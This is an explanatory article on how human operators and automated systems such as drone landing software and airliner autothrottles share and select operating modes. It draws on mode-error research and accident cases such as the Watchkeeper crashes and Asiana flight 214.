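# How Human Operators and Autonomous Systems Agree on an Operating Mode: Shared Situation Awareness in Supervisory Control

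## Supervisory control, operating modes and the authority to choose them

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, while the system carries out the task. People supervise power stations, aircraft, ships and robots in this way. Most of these machines can divide the work with their operators in more than one way, so a person or a piece of software has to decide which division applies at any given moment.

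*Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) describes three ways to land a drone. The operator can fly it down by remote control. The autopilot can land it while the operator keeps a veto, which is the power to disconnect the autopilot and take over the landing. Or the autopilot can land it with no possibility of intervention. Each is an operating mode, a state of the system that fixes how it behaves and which decisions belong to the operator and which to the machine. Mode selection is the decision about which mode is active now, whoever makes it.

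The word "supervisory" comes from the workplace, where a boss gives general instructions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and a summary comes back up. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) draws that comparison. It is the report of a workshop that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, chaired for the US National Research Council. Under its strict definition, the computer between the person and the machine must close a control loop itself, repeatedly reading its sensors and correcting its course without waiting for the person. An autopilot on final approach does this, but a drone under remote control does not. Manual landing is therefore an unusual operating mode, because a supervisor who selects it acts as a pilot until the mode ends.

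The same report divides the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Small adjustments happen constantly during monitoring, while lessons reach the planning stage only over long intervals. Changing the mode can be a small part of this cycle. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example, an elevator operator sees a late passenger and presses the "door open" button, which overrides the automatic closing.

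### A drone that lands itself

Few real aircraft separate the three landing modes that clearly. The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone weighing up to half a tonne, cannot be landed manually. According to the UK Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the on-board computer has full control of the flying surfaces, and the crew in the ground station can only send it commands.

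At the last waypoint of the route, Watchkeeper's computer lowers the flaps, switches on two laser altimeters and aims for a glide path of 3 degrees. It halves the slope seven metres above the runway, and at one metre it starts checking for touchdown. The software infers contact from the jolt, by comparing vertical acceleration with the rate at which the nose pitches. Watchkeeper has no wheel switch to detect touchdown because some of the switches on an earlier drone failed, and Thales, the manufacturer, expected rough landing strips to damage them.

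The computer checks the drone's position, speed and sensors against fixed limits throughout the descent. If a value goes outside them, the computer normally aborts the landing, flies the drone to a go-around point and reports the reason to the crew. The crew can also abort the landing. They can switch off many of the computer's abort conditions one by one before the approach, or all of them with a setting called Master Override. After that, only the crew can abort the landing. The manufacturer recommends Master Override when a second attempt would put people at greater risk.

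### Levels and stages

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does without the operator, from fully manual to fully automatic. The usual measure is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In the condensed version that most later authors print, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 up it acts on its own, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards, with the computer ignoring the person at level 10.

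Manual landing is at level 1, and landing without possible intervention is at level 7 or above. Landing with a veto is close to level 6 but doesn't quite fit, because at that level the operator can veto an action before the machine starts it, while the drone's operator vetoes the landing when the aircraft is already descending.

The usefulness of a veto depends on how long the operator has to use it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan discuss the Patriot air-defence missile in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In its semi-automatic mode (level 5), an operator must approve each launch. In its automatic mode (level 6), the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews typically left the system in automatic, and in March and April 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues consider 15 seconds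 too short to sort out the false targets that the radar was known to produce, let alone to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

A single number also hides where in the task the machine's help goes, one of several complaints about the scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages:

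- information acquisition
- information analysis
- decision and action selection
- action implementation

Each stage can have its own level of automation. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) illustrate this with THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its automation is fairly high in the first three stages and low in the last, so a person controls execution.

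The effect of a machine's errors depends on which stage is automated. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants chose enemy targets on a simulated battlefield and matched friendly units to them. One computer aid only listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others ranked the pairings or recommended the best. The aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in another. When the aids were right, recommendations made people faster and more accurate than lists did. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with every kind of recommendation but not with the plain list. The drop was larger with the more reliable aid, presumably because people had less reason to check it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate the first two stages heavily but should keep automation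 of the decision stage at a moderate level where lives are at stake. Because the evidence comes from a simulation of one kind of task, it supports this approach as a default more than as a rule.

On Watchkeeper, the machine performs all four stages of a normal landing, and the crew share only the decision to abort. Master Override changes only that decision. The computer still measures height, works out whether the drone has touched down, and moves the controls accordingly.

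### What the operator knows

An operator needs situation awareness to choose a mode sensibly. Mica Endsley's standard account has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Cummings and colleagues say that researchers dispute how closely situation awareness tracks performance. A Watchkeeper flight in October 2014 shows why the two may not match.

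FlightGlobal summarised the official findings on that flight, a training sortie at West Wales Airport. The crew decided to bring the drone home because thunderstorms were forecast. They perceived a wet runway, understood that the laser altimeters might misread over it, and projected that the computer would abort the approach if it found a height discrepancy. They had situation awareness at all three levels, and they acted on it by overriding the altimeter check and then selecting Master Override. In turbulence close to the ground, the computer registered a touchdown while the drone was still 10 to 15 feet up. It pushed the nose down, as it would on the runway, and the drone dived into the ground. The landing system reported to the crew that the drone had landed, and they learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency.

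The crew had foreseen a needless abort but not a false landing, and no display in front of them showed the false landing.

### Two kinds of authority

The crew at West Wales never touched the drone's controls, but they made a decision that shaped its landing. Saget and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of authority involved. An operating mode gives the operator and the machine authority to act within it, such as by steering, aborting or cutting the engine. The authority to select the mode is higher, because selecting a mode assigns those responsibilities. Designers must build this higher authority into some decision process, because the operator may prefer a different mode from the one the machine would select.

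They must also do so many times. Saget and colleagues divide each task into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme from the military strategist John Boyd that is similar to the four stages above. Every stage of every task needs an active mode, so a drone crew that chooses "automatic landing" is choosing several modes at once.

On Watchkeeper, both the crew and the computer can select modes. The crew set the overrides before the approach, and the computer switches itself into take-off mode when it aborts a landing. These powers conflicted in June 2018, when a Watchkeeper came down beyond its planned touchdown point and the computer failed to register the landing (Forces News, 2019). Near the end of the runway the computer aborted the landing and powered up the engine, and the aircraft climbed. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree.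 UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* quotes the official report as finding that pressing the engine cut "was the cause of the accident".

That verdict is true of the last step in the accident. A drone that aborts a landing is designed to fly to its go-around point, from which the crew can try again, and cutting the engine is far more appropriate when a drone is on the ground than when it is climbing away. But the computer had selected take-off because it had failed to detect that the drone had already landed. The computer and the crew each had the authority to act as they did, and their two choices together wrecked the aircraft.

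### Six representations

Any preference for a mode depends on some picture of what is going on. Saget and colleagues divide these pictures into models of the situation, the system and the operator. They also claim that as the operator's and the machine's models converge, so will their preferences about the mode. Each side holds all three models, making six in total. For a drone landing, the six might contain the following.

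| Model of | Held by the operator | Held by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Weather, state of the runway, people nearby | Height of the runway, position of the landing site |
| The system | Overrides in force, what the drone does after an abort | Airspeed, health of the sensors, current flight mode |
| The operator | Own skill, workload and readiness | Whether a crew is in contact, busy or able to take over |

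Losing any one of them does its own sort of damage, and drone accidents supply examples for most.

An operator without a model of the situation cannot judge which mode suits it or tell when the current mode has stopped working. Remote crews are prone to lacking such a model because, as Saget and colleagues point out, they do not share a physical space with the vehicle. The crew in the ground station at West Wales, for example, felt no jolt from the vehicle.

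An operator who lacks a model of the system chooses modes by their labels. On Watchkeeper, the labels could mislead. The Defence Safety Authority's inquiry lists as a known problem that two of the overrides, for ground proximity and altitude deviation, are swapped, so a crew relying on the name may disable a different safeguard from the one they intended. The gap in knowledge extended beyond the crews. Janes reported that, after two more crashes in 2017, a former head of the authority criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". Even an operator with a good general model needs current facts. In April 2026 another drone, a Tekever AR3, stalled while changing from vertical to winged flight. The UK's air accident investigators, the AAIB (2026), record the operating company's assessment that the remote pilot had missed a check that the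 drone had enough forward speed for the change.

Operators also need a fair estimate of their own ability, since choosing between manual and automatic control partly means comparing themselves with the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which relative novices could do a task themselves or hand it to a computer algorithm. They might choose the computer even though readily available evidence showed that they were faster and better at the task. Conversely, an operator who distrusts a sound system will waste time checking it or take over a job that the machine does better.

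A machine with a faulty model of the situation executes actions well but at the wrong moment. Such errors occurred in the crashes of 2014 and 2018, when the computer registered a landing that had not happened in one case and failed to register an actual landing in the other. Touchdown involves both the drone and the runway, so the situation and the system are not sharply separate. A machine without a sound model of itself cannot determine what it is able to do next. Janes attributes the first crash of 2017 to ice in the pitot head, part of the probe that measures airspeed. The ice eventually disrupted the flight-control system, and the drone stalled.

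The machine's model of the operator is the one designers most easily leave out. None of the abort causes that the Watchkeeper inquiry lists concerns whether the crew are overloaded or have understood the last message. The closest is a check for lost communication with the ground station. Without a model of the operator, a machine may hand over a task to someone who cannot take it, or withhold help from someone who needs it. Saget and colleagues planned a rough substitute for such a model in SMAART, their prototype in which one person supervises a dozen drones patrolling a simulated airbase. The software would estimate workload from recent events, ranging from "no commands sent" at the low end to several alarms within a few minutes at the high end. Because this method does not measure the operator directly, two operators facing the same alarms would get the same score, although, as Cummings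 and colleagues observe, some people can handle far more work than others.

Most of these failures involve a model that was present and wrong, which can be worse than having none. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gives the distinction a mathematical form. Knowledge, in Sheridan's sense, is how specific a model's expectations are: the entropy, or uncertainty, of having no expectation at all, minus the entropy of the expectation the model actually holds. Calibration is how well those expectations match a reference. One measure of the mismatch is

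C = Σ q log(q / p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each possible state, q is the probability in the reference, and the sum runs over all states. Apply this to the drone of 2014, treating "on the ground" and "in the air" as equally likely beforehand. The computer registered "on the ground" with no allowance for doubt, so it had the full one bit of knowledge that two states permit. In truth the drone was in the air, a state to which the computer in effect gave a probability of zero, and C is infinite. Sheridan adds that if a model gives a possibility no credence at all, no later evidence can revive it by the ordinary rules of probability.

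The reference in that formula can be either the truth or another party's model, so the formula can also measure the gap between an operator's expectations and a machine's predictions. Either the operator or the machine may have the authority to change the mode, and either may have the less accurate model of the situation. The central question about any such system is therefore who selects the mode, on what knowledge, and with what results.

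## Knowing which mode is active: mode awareness and mode error

An operator has to keep track of the active mode, whether the operator or the machine selected it. Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active, what the system will do in it and what would change it. A pilot can have part of this awareness without the rest. For example, a pilot may see the mode's name but misunderstand what the aircraft does in that mode, or understand the mode well but not expect it to end at a certain altitude.

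Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, liked to say that pilots ask three questions about it: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University added a fourth: how in the world did we get into that mode? Their question appeared in a chapter of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce (1994), the forerunner of their better-known 1995 article.

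An operator who loses track of the active mode may make a mode error, which is an action, or a failure to act, that would suit a different mode. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots enter both the rate and the angle of descent through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. A pilot who wants a 2.5-degree descent but enters 2.5 while the display is still set to rate makes a mode error. At 140 knots, the aircraft would descend about four times as fast as intended.

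Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode is active or what it does. A pilot who thinks the thrust levers are under manual control when the autothrottle is moving them has mode confusion, even before touching anything. An automation surprise happens when the machine does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's research entered a new flight-path target without activating a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond.

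Confusion often leads to an error and then to a surprise, but not always. A surprise can help, because it alerts the operator that something is wrong. The Watchkeeper crew at West Wales in 2014 had no such warning, because the landing system reported a normal landing.

### Modes that change without a command

Early research on mode errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. Mode errors on these devices were errors of commission, meaning that the user did something wrong. The psychologist Donald Norman explained that such errors can be produced by making people do the same thing differently in different modes. A mode error is therefore never the user's fault alone. According to the textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, it requires both a user who loses track of the configuration and a system that interprets the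 same input differently depending on the mode.

Cockpit automation made the problem harder. The flight management system, a computer that pilots can program to fly the aircraft from take-off through landing, gave them at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own rules. Indications of the active modes, previously in one place, were now spread over several displays. A wrong setting could have no visible effect for a long time. Two pilots could also give the system instructions separately, so each might miss what the other had done.

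The most important change for supervisory control was that modes began to switch without a direct command. These indirect transitions can happen when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when the system intervenes to prevent an unsafe condition. They can also be a side effect of an input the pilot made for another reason.

Sarter and Woods illustrate this with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle, the pitch of the nose controls the speed, and the system ignores any altitude limits programmed for the route. Pilots could enter it in three ways:

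- by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob
- by pulling the speed knob while in a mode called EXPEDITE
- by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was already levelling off at its previous target

In Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot took the last route by accident. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of its earlier target altitude, so selecting a lower one also changed the mode. Without engine power, the aircraft had to descend steeply to keep its speed. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover. They infer from these events that the pilot "must not have been aware" of being so close to the old target.

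Indirect transitions, in which the machine changes its own mode, add errors of omission to the older errors of commission. An operator who has lost track of the mode can then cause an accident by doing nothing, whereas with a machine that acts only on command, the confusion does no harm until the operator's next input. Pilots cannot watch every mode indication all the time, so they have to predict when a change is due and check the indications then.

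### Checking two state machines against each other

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to find such traps on paper. Their article *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) models the machine as a state machine, which is a set of states plus the events that move it from one state to another. It models the operator's understanding, which is shaped by training, manuals and displays, as a second, usually simpler state machine. A task specification lists which machine states the operator needs to tell apart. The analyst starts both state machines together, feeds them the same events and records every pair of states they can reach.

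The check tests for three kinds of defect. In an error state, the operator expects one mode and the machine is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that is missing from the operator's model. In an augmenting state, the operator expects a change that the machine will not make.

For example, a simplified version of the Boeing 777 autothrottle has four modes. In SPEED it moves the thrust levers to hold a target airspeed, and in THRUST it moves them to a setting for a climb or descent. In HOLD it leaves the levers where the pilot put them. In OFF it does nothing.

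Pressing the "flight level change" button switches the autothrottle from SPEED to THRUST. Pulling the thrust levers back by hand switches it from THRUST to HOLD, but has no lasting effect in SPEED. Turning off both flight directors, which are the steering cues on the two pilots' displays, returns it from HOLD to SPEED. A disconnect switch turns it off from any mode.

Suppose the operator's model has only two states, "on" and "off", and only the disconnect switch changes the state. "On" means the autothrottle will move the levers when the aircraft needs more power. Under the task specification, the operator needs to know only whether the autothrottle will move the levers.

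| Event | Machine's mode | Operator's model | Will the levers move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | SPEED | On | Yes, and the operator expects it |
| Pilot presses flight level change | THRUST | On | Yes, and the operator expects it |
| Pilot pulls the levers to idle | HOLD | On | No, but the operator expects it |
| Pilot presses the disconnect switch | OFF | Off | No, and the operator knows it |

Four machine states and two operator states make eight possible pairs, and these events can lead to four of them. The pair of HOLD and "on" is an error state.

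The smallest correct model of this machine has all four states. Adding only a third state, "on but passive", to the operator's model would not be enough. Pulling the levers leads to that state from THRUST but not from SPEED, so the operator must tell those two modes apart even though the levers move in both. The operator must also distinguish HOLD from OFF, because switching off the flight directors restores automatic control only from HOLD. Designers can therefore reduce what the operator must know only by simplifying the machine itself.

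Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, approach the same problem through the logic of knowledge. In their framework, an operator can distinguish two conditions of the world only if the operator has different information in each. For example, a driver whose brake-fluid light is off knows that the fluid has not fallen below the critical level, but not whether it is leaking. If the light may be faulty, the driver cannot be sure of the level either. They ask that an operator's knowledge be sound, meaning that everything the operator knows or infers is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system is behaving badly.

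Moses and Shamo distinguish explicit knowledge, which an operator gets from the interface, from mental-model knowledge, which the operator brings to it. To conclude that the engines will stay at idle, a pilot needs both the explicit knowledge that the display reads HOLD and the mental-model knowledge that the autothrottle does not move the levers in HOLD. Moses and Shamo assume that the display is clear enough for its task. A design can pass this kind of analysis and still fail in use because the operator does not look at the display, and it takes experiments to find out whether operators look.

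### What pilots look at and what they miss

Before their main experiment, Sarter and Woods collected descriptions of automation surprises from airline pilots and watched others retrain from older cockpits to computerised ones. They then asked 20 airline pilots to fly a mission on a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a cockpit's functions. The mission included events that would expose gaps in the pilots' understanding. The researchers also questioned the pilots during quiet stretches and after the flight.

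Sarter and Woods preferred events to the better-known method of Mica Endsley, who freezes a simulation, blanks the displays and asks pilots about the situation. They object that pilots who are asked about the mode learn that it matters, and may then recall knowledge they would not have used unprompted. Endsley reports in the same volume that up to three freezes, lasting as long as two minutes, had no significant effect on kills or losses in simulated air combat. That result is reassuring about later performance, but it doesn't answer the objection.

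In the experiment, 65 percent of the pilots did not realise during an aborted take-off that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, so they failed to disconnect it. Yet 15 percent of those pilots could describe the active modes correctly afterwards. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning that the pilots had the facts but did not apply them when they needed them. Only four of the 20 pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of the four was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

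Pilots did little better on other events. When air traffic control asked them to leave the automatic approach mode to avoid a collision, most knew only one of several ways to do it, and 14 thought at least one unsuitable method would work. About half did not know what the system would do if it lost the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides the descent. Only five knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, was available.

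The problems arose mainly in unusual, time-critical situations that the researchers had deliberately included, so the percentages don't indicate how often pilots lose track of modes on an ordinary flight. They do show that working pilots can have large gaps in their knowledge that routine flying does not expose.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) added eye tracking. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation Mumaw gave while working at Boeing, describes the design. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400. They flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers changed the runway, altered altitude limits and made the display show modes that did not match what the aircraft was doing. They recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions, and tested their understanding of the automation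 after the flight.

The pilots looked at basic flight parameters far more than at indications of how they had set up the automation. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves and often did not notice when the system changed mode on its own.

In one event the researchers put the aircraft in a mode called VNAV ALT during the cruise. In that mode the aircraft holds its altitude and does not descend at the planned point. The correct mode was VNAV PTH. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in VNAV PTH in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at VNAV ALT on the display and did not try to change it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

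The remaining seven pilots did not look at the indication, so a more conspicuous display might have helped them. It would have helped the nine who looked less than it helped these seven, because the nine may not have understood the difference between two similarly named modes, or may have looked at the label without taking it in. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which almost half of the viewers, who were following the action in a video, failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it.

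Looking and understanding also depend on each other. A pilot who does not know that an action can change the mode has no reason to check the mode after taking it. Mumaw's presentation traced many of the gaps to training, which covered how to operate each mode but not much about why or when to use it. Pilots had to learn the rest on the job, which was hard because the cockpit gave little feedback about the underlying logic.

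Eye tracking has since become easier to use. Dolan (2026) reports in *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* that researchers can now tell from gaze alone which of two pilots is flying and which is monitoring. An airline might use this to check whether a monitoring pilot scans the instruments properly. But the nine 747 pilots also looked in the right place, so the airline would also need to test whether the pilot acts on what the display shows.

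### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco after its engines had been at idle for most of the last part of the approach. Three of the 291 passengers died. The accident is among the clearest cases of a mode problem in an airliner, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documented it almost second by second.

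The pilot flying Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was a captain training on the 777, with an instructor monitoring from the other seat and a relief first officer observing from behind. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains that the aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster. That mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude for a missed approach. The aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, so it began to climb. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an NTSB investigator named Bramble as saying that the pilot had apparently forgotten the setting.

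The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD mode. Roger Cox, another NTSB investigator, describes a sensible reason for this mode. On older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle first. With HOLD, the autothrottle detects the adjustment and stops controlling the thrust.

All this took about seven seconds. It began with a mode error, since flight level change would have been suitable only if the selected altitude had been below the aircraft. The climb was an automation surprise, and the pilot's reaction triggered an indirect transition. An error of omission followed, as nobody added thrust for more than a minute. The times and speeds in the table come from the full NTSB report, which James Albright quotes at length in a case study.

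| Time | Event | Autothrottle | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:29 | Pilot flying disconnects the autopilot | THR (thrust) | 169 knots |
| 11:26:38 | Pilots set a target speed of 137 knots, with the levers already at idle | HOLD | 165 knots |
| 11:27:15 | Aircraft passes 500 feet | HOLD | 137 knots |
| 11:27:31 | Aircraft passes 219 feet, well below the glide path | HOLD | 122 knots |
| 11:27:39 | Caution alert sounds at 124 feet | HOLD | 114 knots |

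The instructor pushed the levers forward about four seconds after the alert. By then the autothrottle had been in HOLD for some 70 seconds.

Each pilot's main display showed the mode change, but none of the three pilots recalled seeing it. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation notes that the pilot flying had not called out his selection of flight level change. The instructor was probably waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps further, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*.

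Even a pilot who saw the word HOLD might not have taken it as a warning. Less than five minutes earlier, during the same descent, the autothrottle had also been in HOLD with flight level change selected. That was harmless because the autopilot was still flying and could maintain the speed by adjusting the pitch. After the pilot disconnected the autopilot, the same indication meant that no automatic system was controlling the speed.

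The crew nearly fixed the problem by accident. The pilot flying called for the flight directors to be switched off, but only the one on his side was. AIN reports that switching off both at once, as Asiana's procedures required for a visual approach, would have let the autothrottle control the speed again.

UPI's *NTSB* (2013) reported that the pilot flying told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD. In effect, he was using the two-state model from the example above. Bramble added that the pilot expected the autothrottle to resume control after his manual override, and to engage by itself if the speed fell too low. The 777 has this "wake-up" feature, but it does not work in HOLD, so he was also expecting a change that the machine would not make. The instructor noticed a speed of about 120 knots at around 200 feet and thought that the autothrottle might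 not be working, although it was operating as Boeing had designed it to.

FlightGlobal reported during the NTSB's hearing that other 777 and 787 pilots had also misunderstood how the autothrottle and autopilot interact. According to Informa Markets, more experienced 777 pilots called the problem the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change.

### An explanation or a label

A loss of mode awareness does not explain a crash if the evidence for the loss is the crash itself. This is often the case, as in the inference about the pilot at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods are wary of such explanations. They regard "situation awareness" as "just a label" for several mental activities, such as directing attention and simulating what will happen next, and they would rather study those activities than argue over the definition.

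There is independent evidence of what the pilots at San Francisco believed, so the concept can be tested a little further. Noticing the word HOLD would probably not have made the pilot flying push the levers forward, because he lacked a correct rule about the mode. By his own account, he believed that the autothrottle worked in HOLD too.

Yet he may have been told the rule. UPI reported that two pilots who took a class with him that April said the class instructor had specifically warned them that the autothrottle would not re-engage on its own after going into HOLD. If he heard and understood the warning, his knowledge was inert in Sarter and Woods's sense. The instructor pilot on the flight, by contrast, was occupied with the flaps when the mode changed, and his thought that the autothrottle had stopped working suggests that he did not know which mode it was in.

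"Loss of mode awareness" covers all of these problems, but their remedies differ. A better display or a spoken callout helps a pilot who missed the change, and the NTSB (2014) recommended that Asiana reinforce callouts when pilots use the mode control panel. A pilot who believes a false rule about the modes needs better manuals or a simpler machine, and one who forgets the rule under pressure needs practice in using it. Asiana wanted the machine changed, arguing that the autothrottle should have kept the proper speed after going into HOLD (Claims Journal, 2014). The same article noted that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

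In some accidents, even a pilot who had studied the manuals carefully could misunderstand the automation. In February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed on approach to Amsterdam after a faulty left radio altimeter caused the autothrottle to idle the engines, as it would just before touchdown. The crew had selected the autopilot that uses the right altimeter, and their manuals and training suggested that this protected them against a fault on the left. Sidney Dekker, in a human factors report on the accident, points out that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter, whichever autopilot was on, and that this was not in the pilots' documentation. To say that this crew lost mode awareness would blame them for a misunderstanding that their training had, in effect, taught them. Comparing a state machine drawn from the wiring with one drawn from the manual could have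 exposed the mismatch before anyone flew.

The concept explains more about groups of pilots than about a single crew. Two decades before the Asiana crash, Sarter and Woods showed that pilots misunderstand mode changes they did not command, and that they do so most often in unusual situations under time pressure. In the later eye-tracking study, pilots looked directly at a wrong mode and did nothing. Neither finding depended on an accident, and together they make a crash like Asiana's unsurprising.

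They do not account for all of it. Airspeed was on the display throughout, and a pilot can see that 122 knots is too slow for a target of 137 without understanding HOLD. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy is related to the mode, because a pilot who believes that the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to check it. But the crew also delayed the go-around after noticing that they were low and slow, and confusion about the mode does not explain that delay.

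## How the mode in use changes what the operator knows

The pilot of Asiana flight 214 wrongly trusted the autothrottle and neglected the airspeed, but people can also check less when their trust in automation is well founded. Someone flying a drone by hand has to track its height constantly, while someone who has left the landing to the autopilot can get by without knowing it. The mode in use therefore changes the situation awareness that the operator relies on to choose the next mode.

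The drawback of this is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise an automated task tend to notice trouble later and take over less well than people who have been doing the task themselves. The problem has at least three causes.

Operators may watch a task less when it is automated. This is often sensible, since a main reason for automating a task is to free the operator for other work. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation in a simulated weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots tracked more accurately with either form of automation than under manual control, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

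Operators who do watch may still take in less, because they process the information passively. Choosing an action forces a person to work out what the readings mean, and people generally remember what they have worked out better than what they have only seen. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids often automate a person's analysis when their designers meant only to support it, which risks turning the decision-maker into a passive supervisor.

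The third cause is poorer feedback. Automation can remove cues that a person would get from doing the task, or fail to replace them with anything as clear. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that human factors specialists should focus on this problem, because an interface has to show what the automation is doing both when it fails and when it works as designed but still leads to an accident.

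Each cause needs its own remedy, as with lapses of mode awareness. Loss of skill is a further problem, because a pilot who rarely flies by hand may understand a situation and still handle the aircraft badly.

### Which part of the work to hand over

If passive processing matters, the effect of a mode should depend on which part of the task the machine does. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested this with 30 people in a simulated control task. They divided the task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each level of automation was a different assignment of these functions to the person, the computer or both. The automation failed several times during the trials, so they could measure recovery as well as normal performance.

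Automating implementation improved performance most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Automating selection lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

Performance was worst when the person and the computer generated options together, and significantly lower than when either did so alone. In one such arrangement, the computer lists options, the person may choose from the list or add to it, and the computer carries out the choice. Performance was probably lower because the operator has to read and judge the computer's options as well as think up others. Designers often favour this kind of sharing because it keeps the operator involved, although that involvement takes time.

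The rise in situation awareness is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more automation means less knowledge. An operator who no longer has to choose may use the spare attention to watch the process or to do something else, depending largely on what else there is to do.

### Four drones and a veto

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had each operator supervise four simulated drones that had to destroy targets at scheduled times. The drones flew themselves in every condition, and only the help operators received with scheduling and firing varied. The levels in the table are approximate positions on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

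| Decision support | Level | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the schedule in a text table |
| Passive | 2 | Drew the schedule as a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | 4 | Added predictions of busy periods to the timeline and suggested changes |
| Super-active | 6 | Used the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected |

The super-active version uses management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the operator vetoes the action. The operator had up to 30 seconds to veto, about twice as long as a Patriot crew had.

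Twelve people took part, three with each version. They completed one session with seven unexpected events, such as new threats and targets, and another with thirteen, some in quick bursts. The researchers sent questions through a chat window during the sessions to measure situation awareness.

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report that management by exception seemed to improve drone operators' understanding of current events, although the difference between versions was only marginally significant. Operators had fewer actions to perform and so had more time to watch the screen, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Management by exception performed best on several measures, but it also led to more strikes on targets that the drones should not have attacked.

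Those strikes happened after commanders had removed a target from the schedule and announced the change in the chat window. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, meaning that operators let the computer fire without looking for evidence that it was wrong. The support for this is weak, because there were only eight mistaken strikes in the experiment, seven of them in the busier session, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Operators with the manual version made more of these errors than those with the passive or active versions, and trust in automatic firing cannot explain their mistakes because they had to fire every weapon themselves. They may have been too busy to keep up with the messages.

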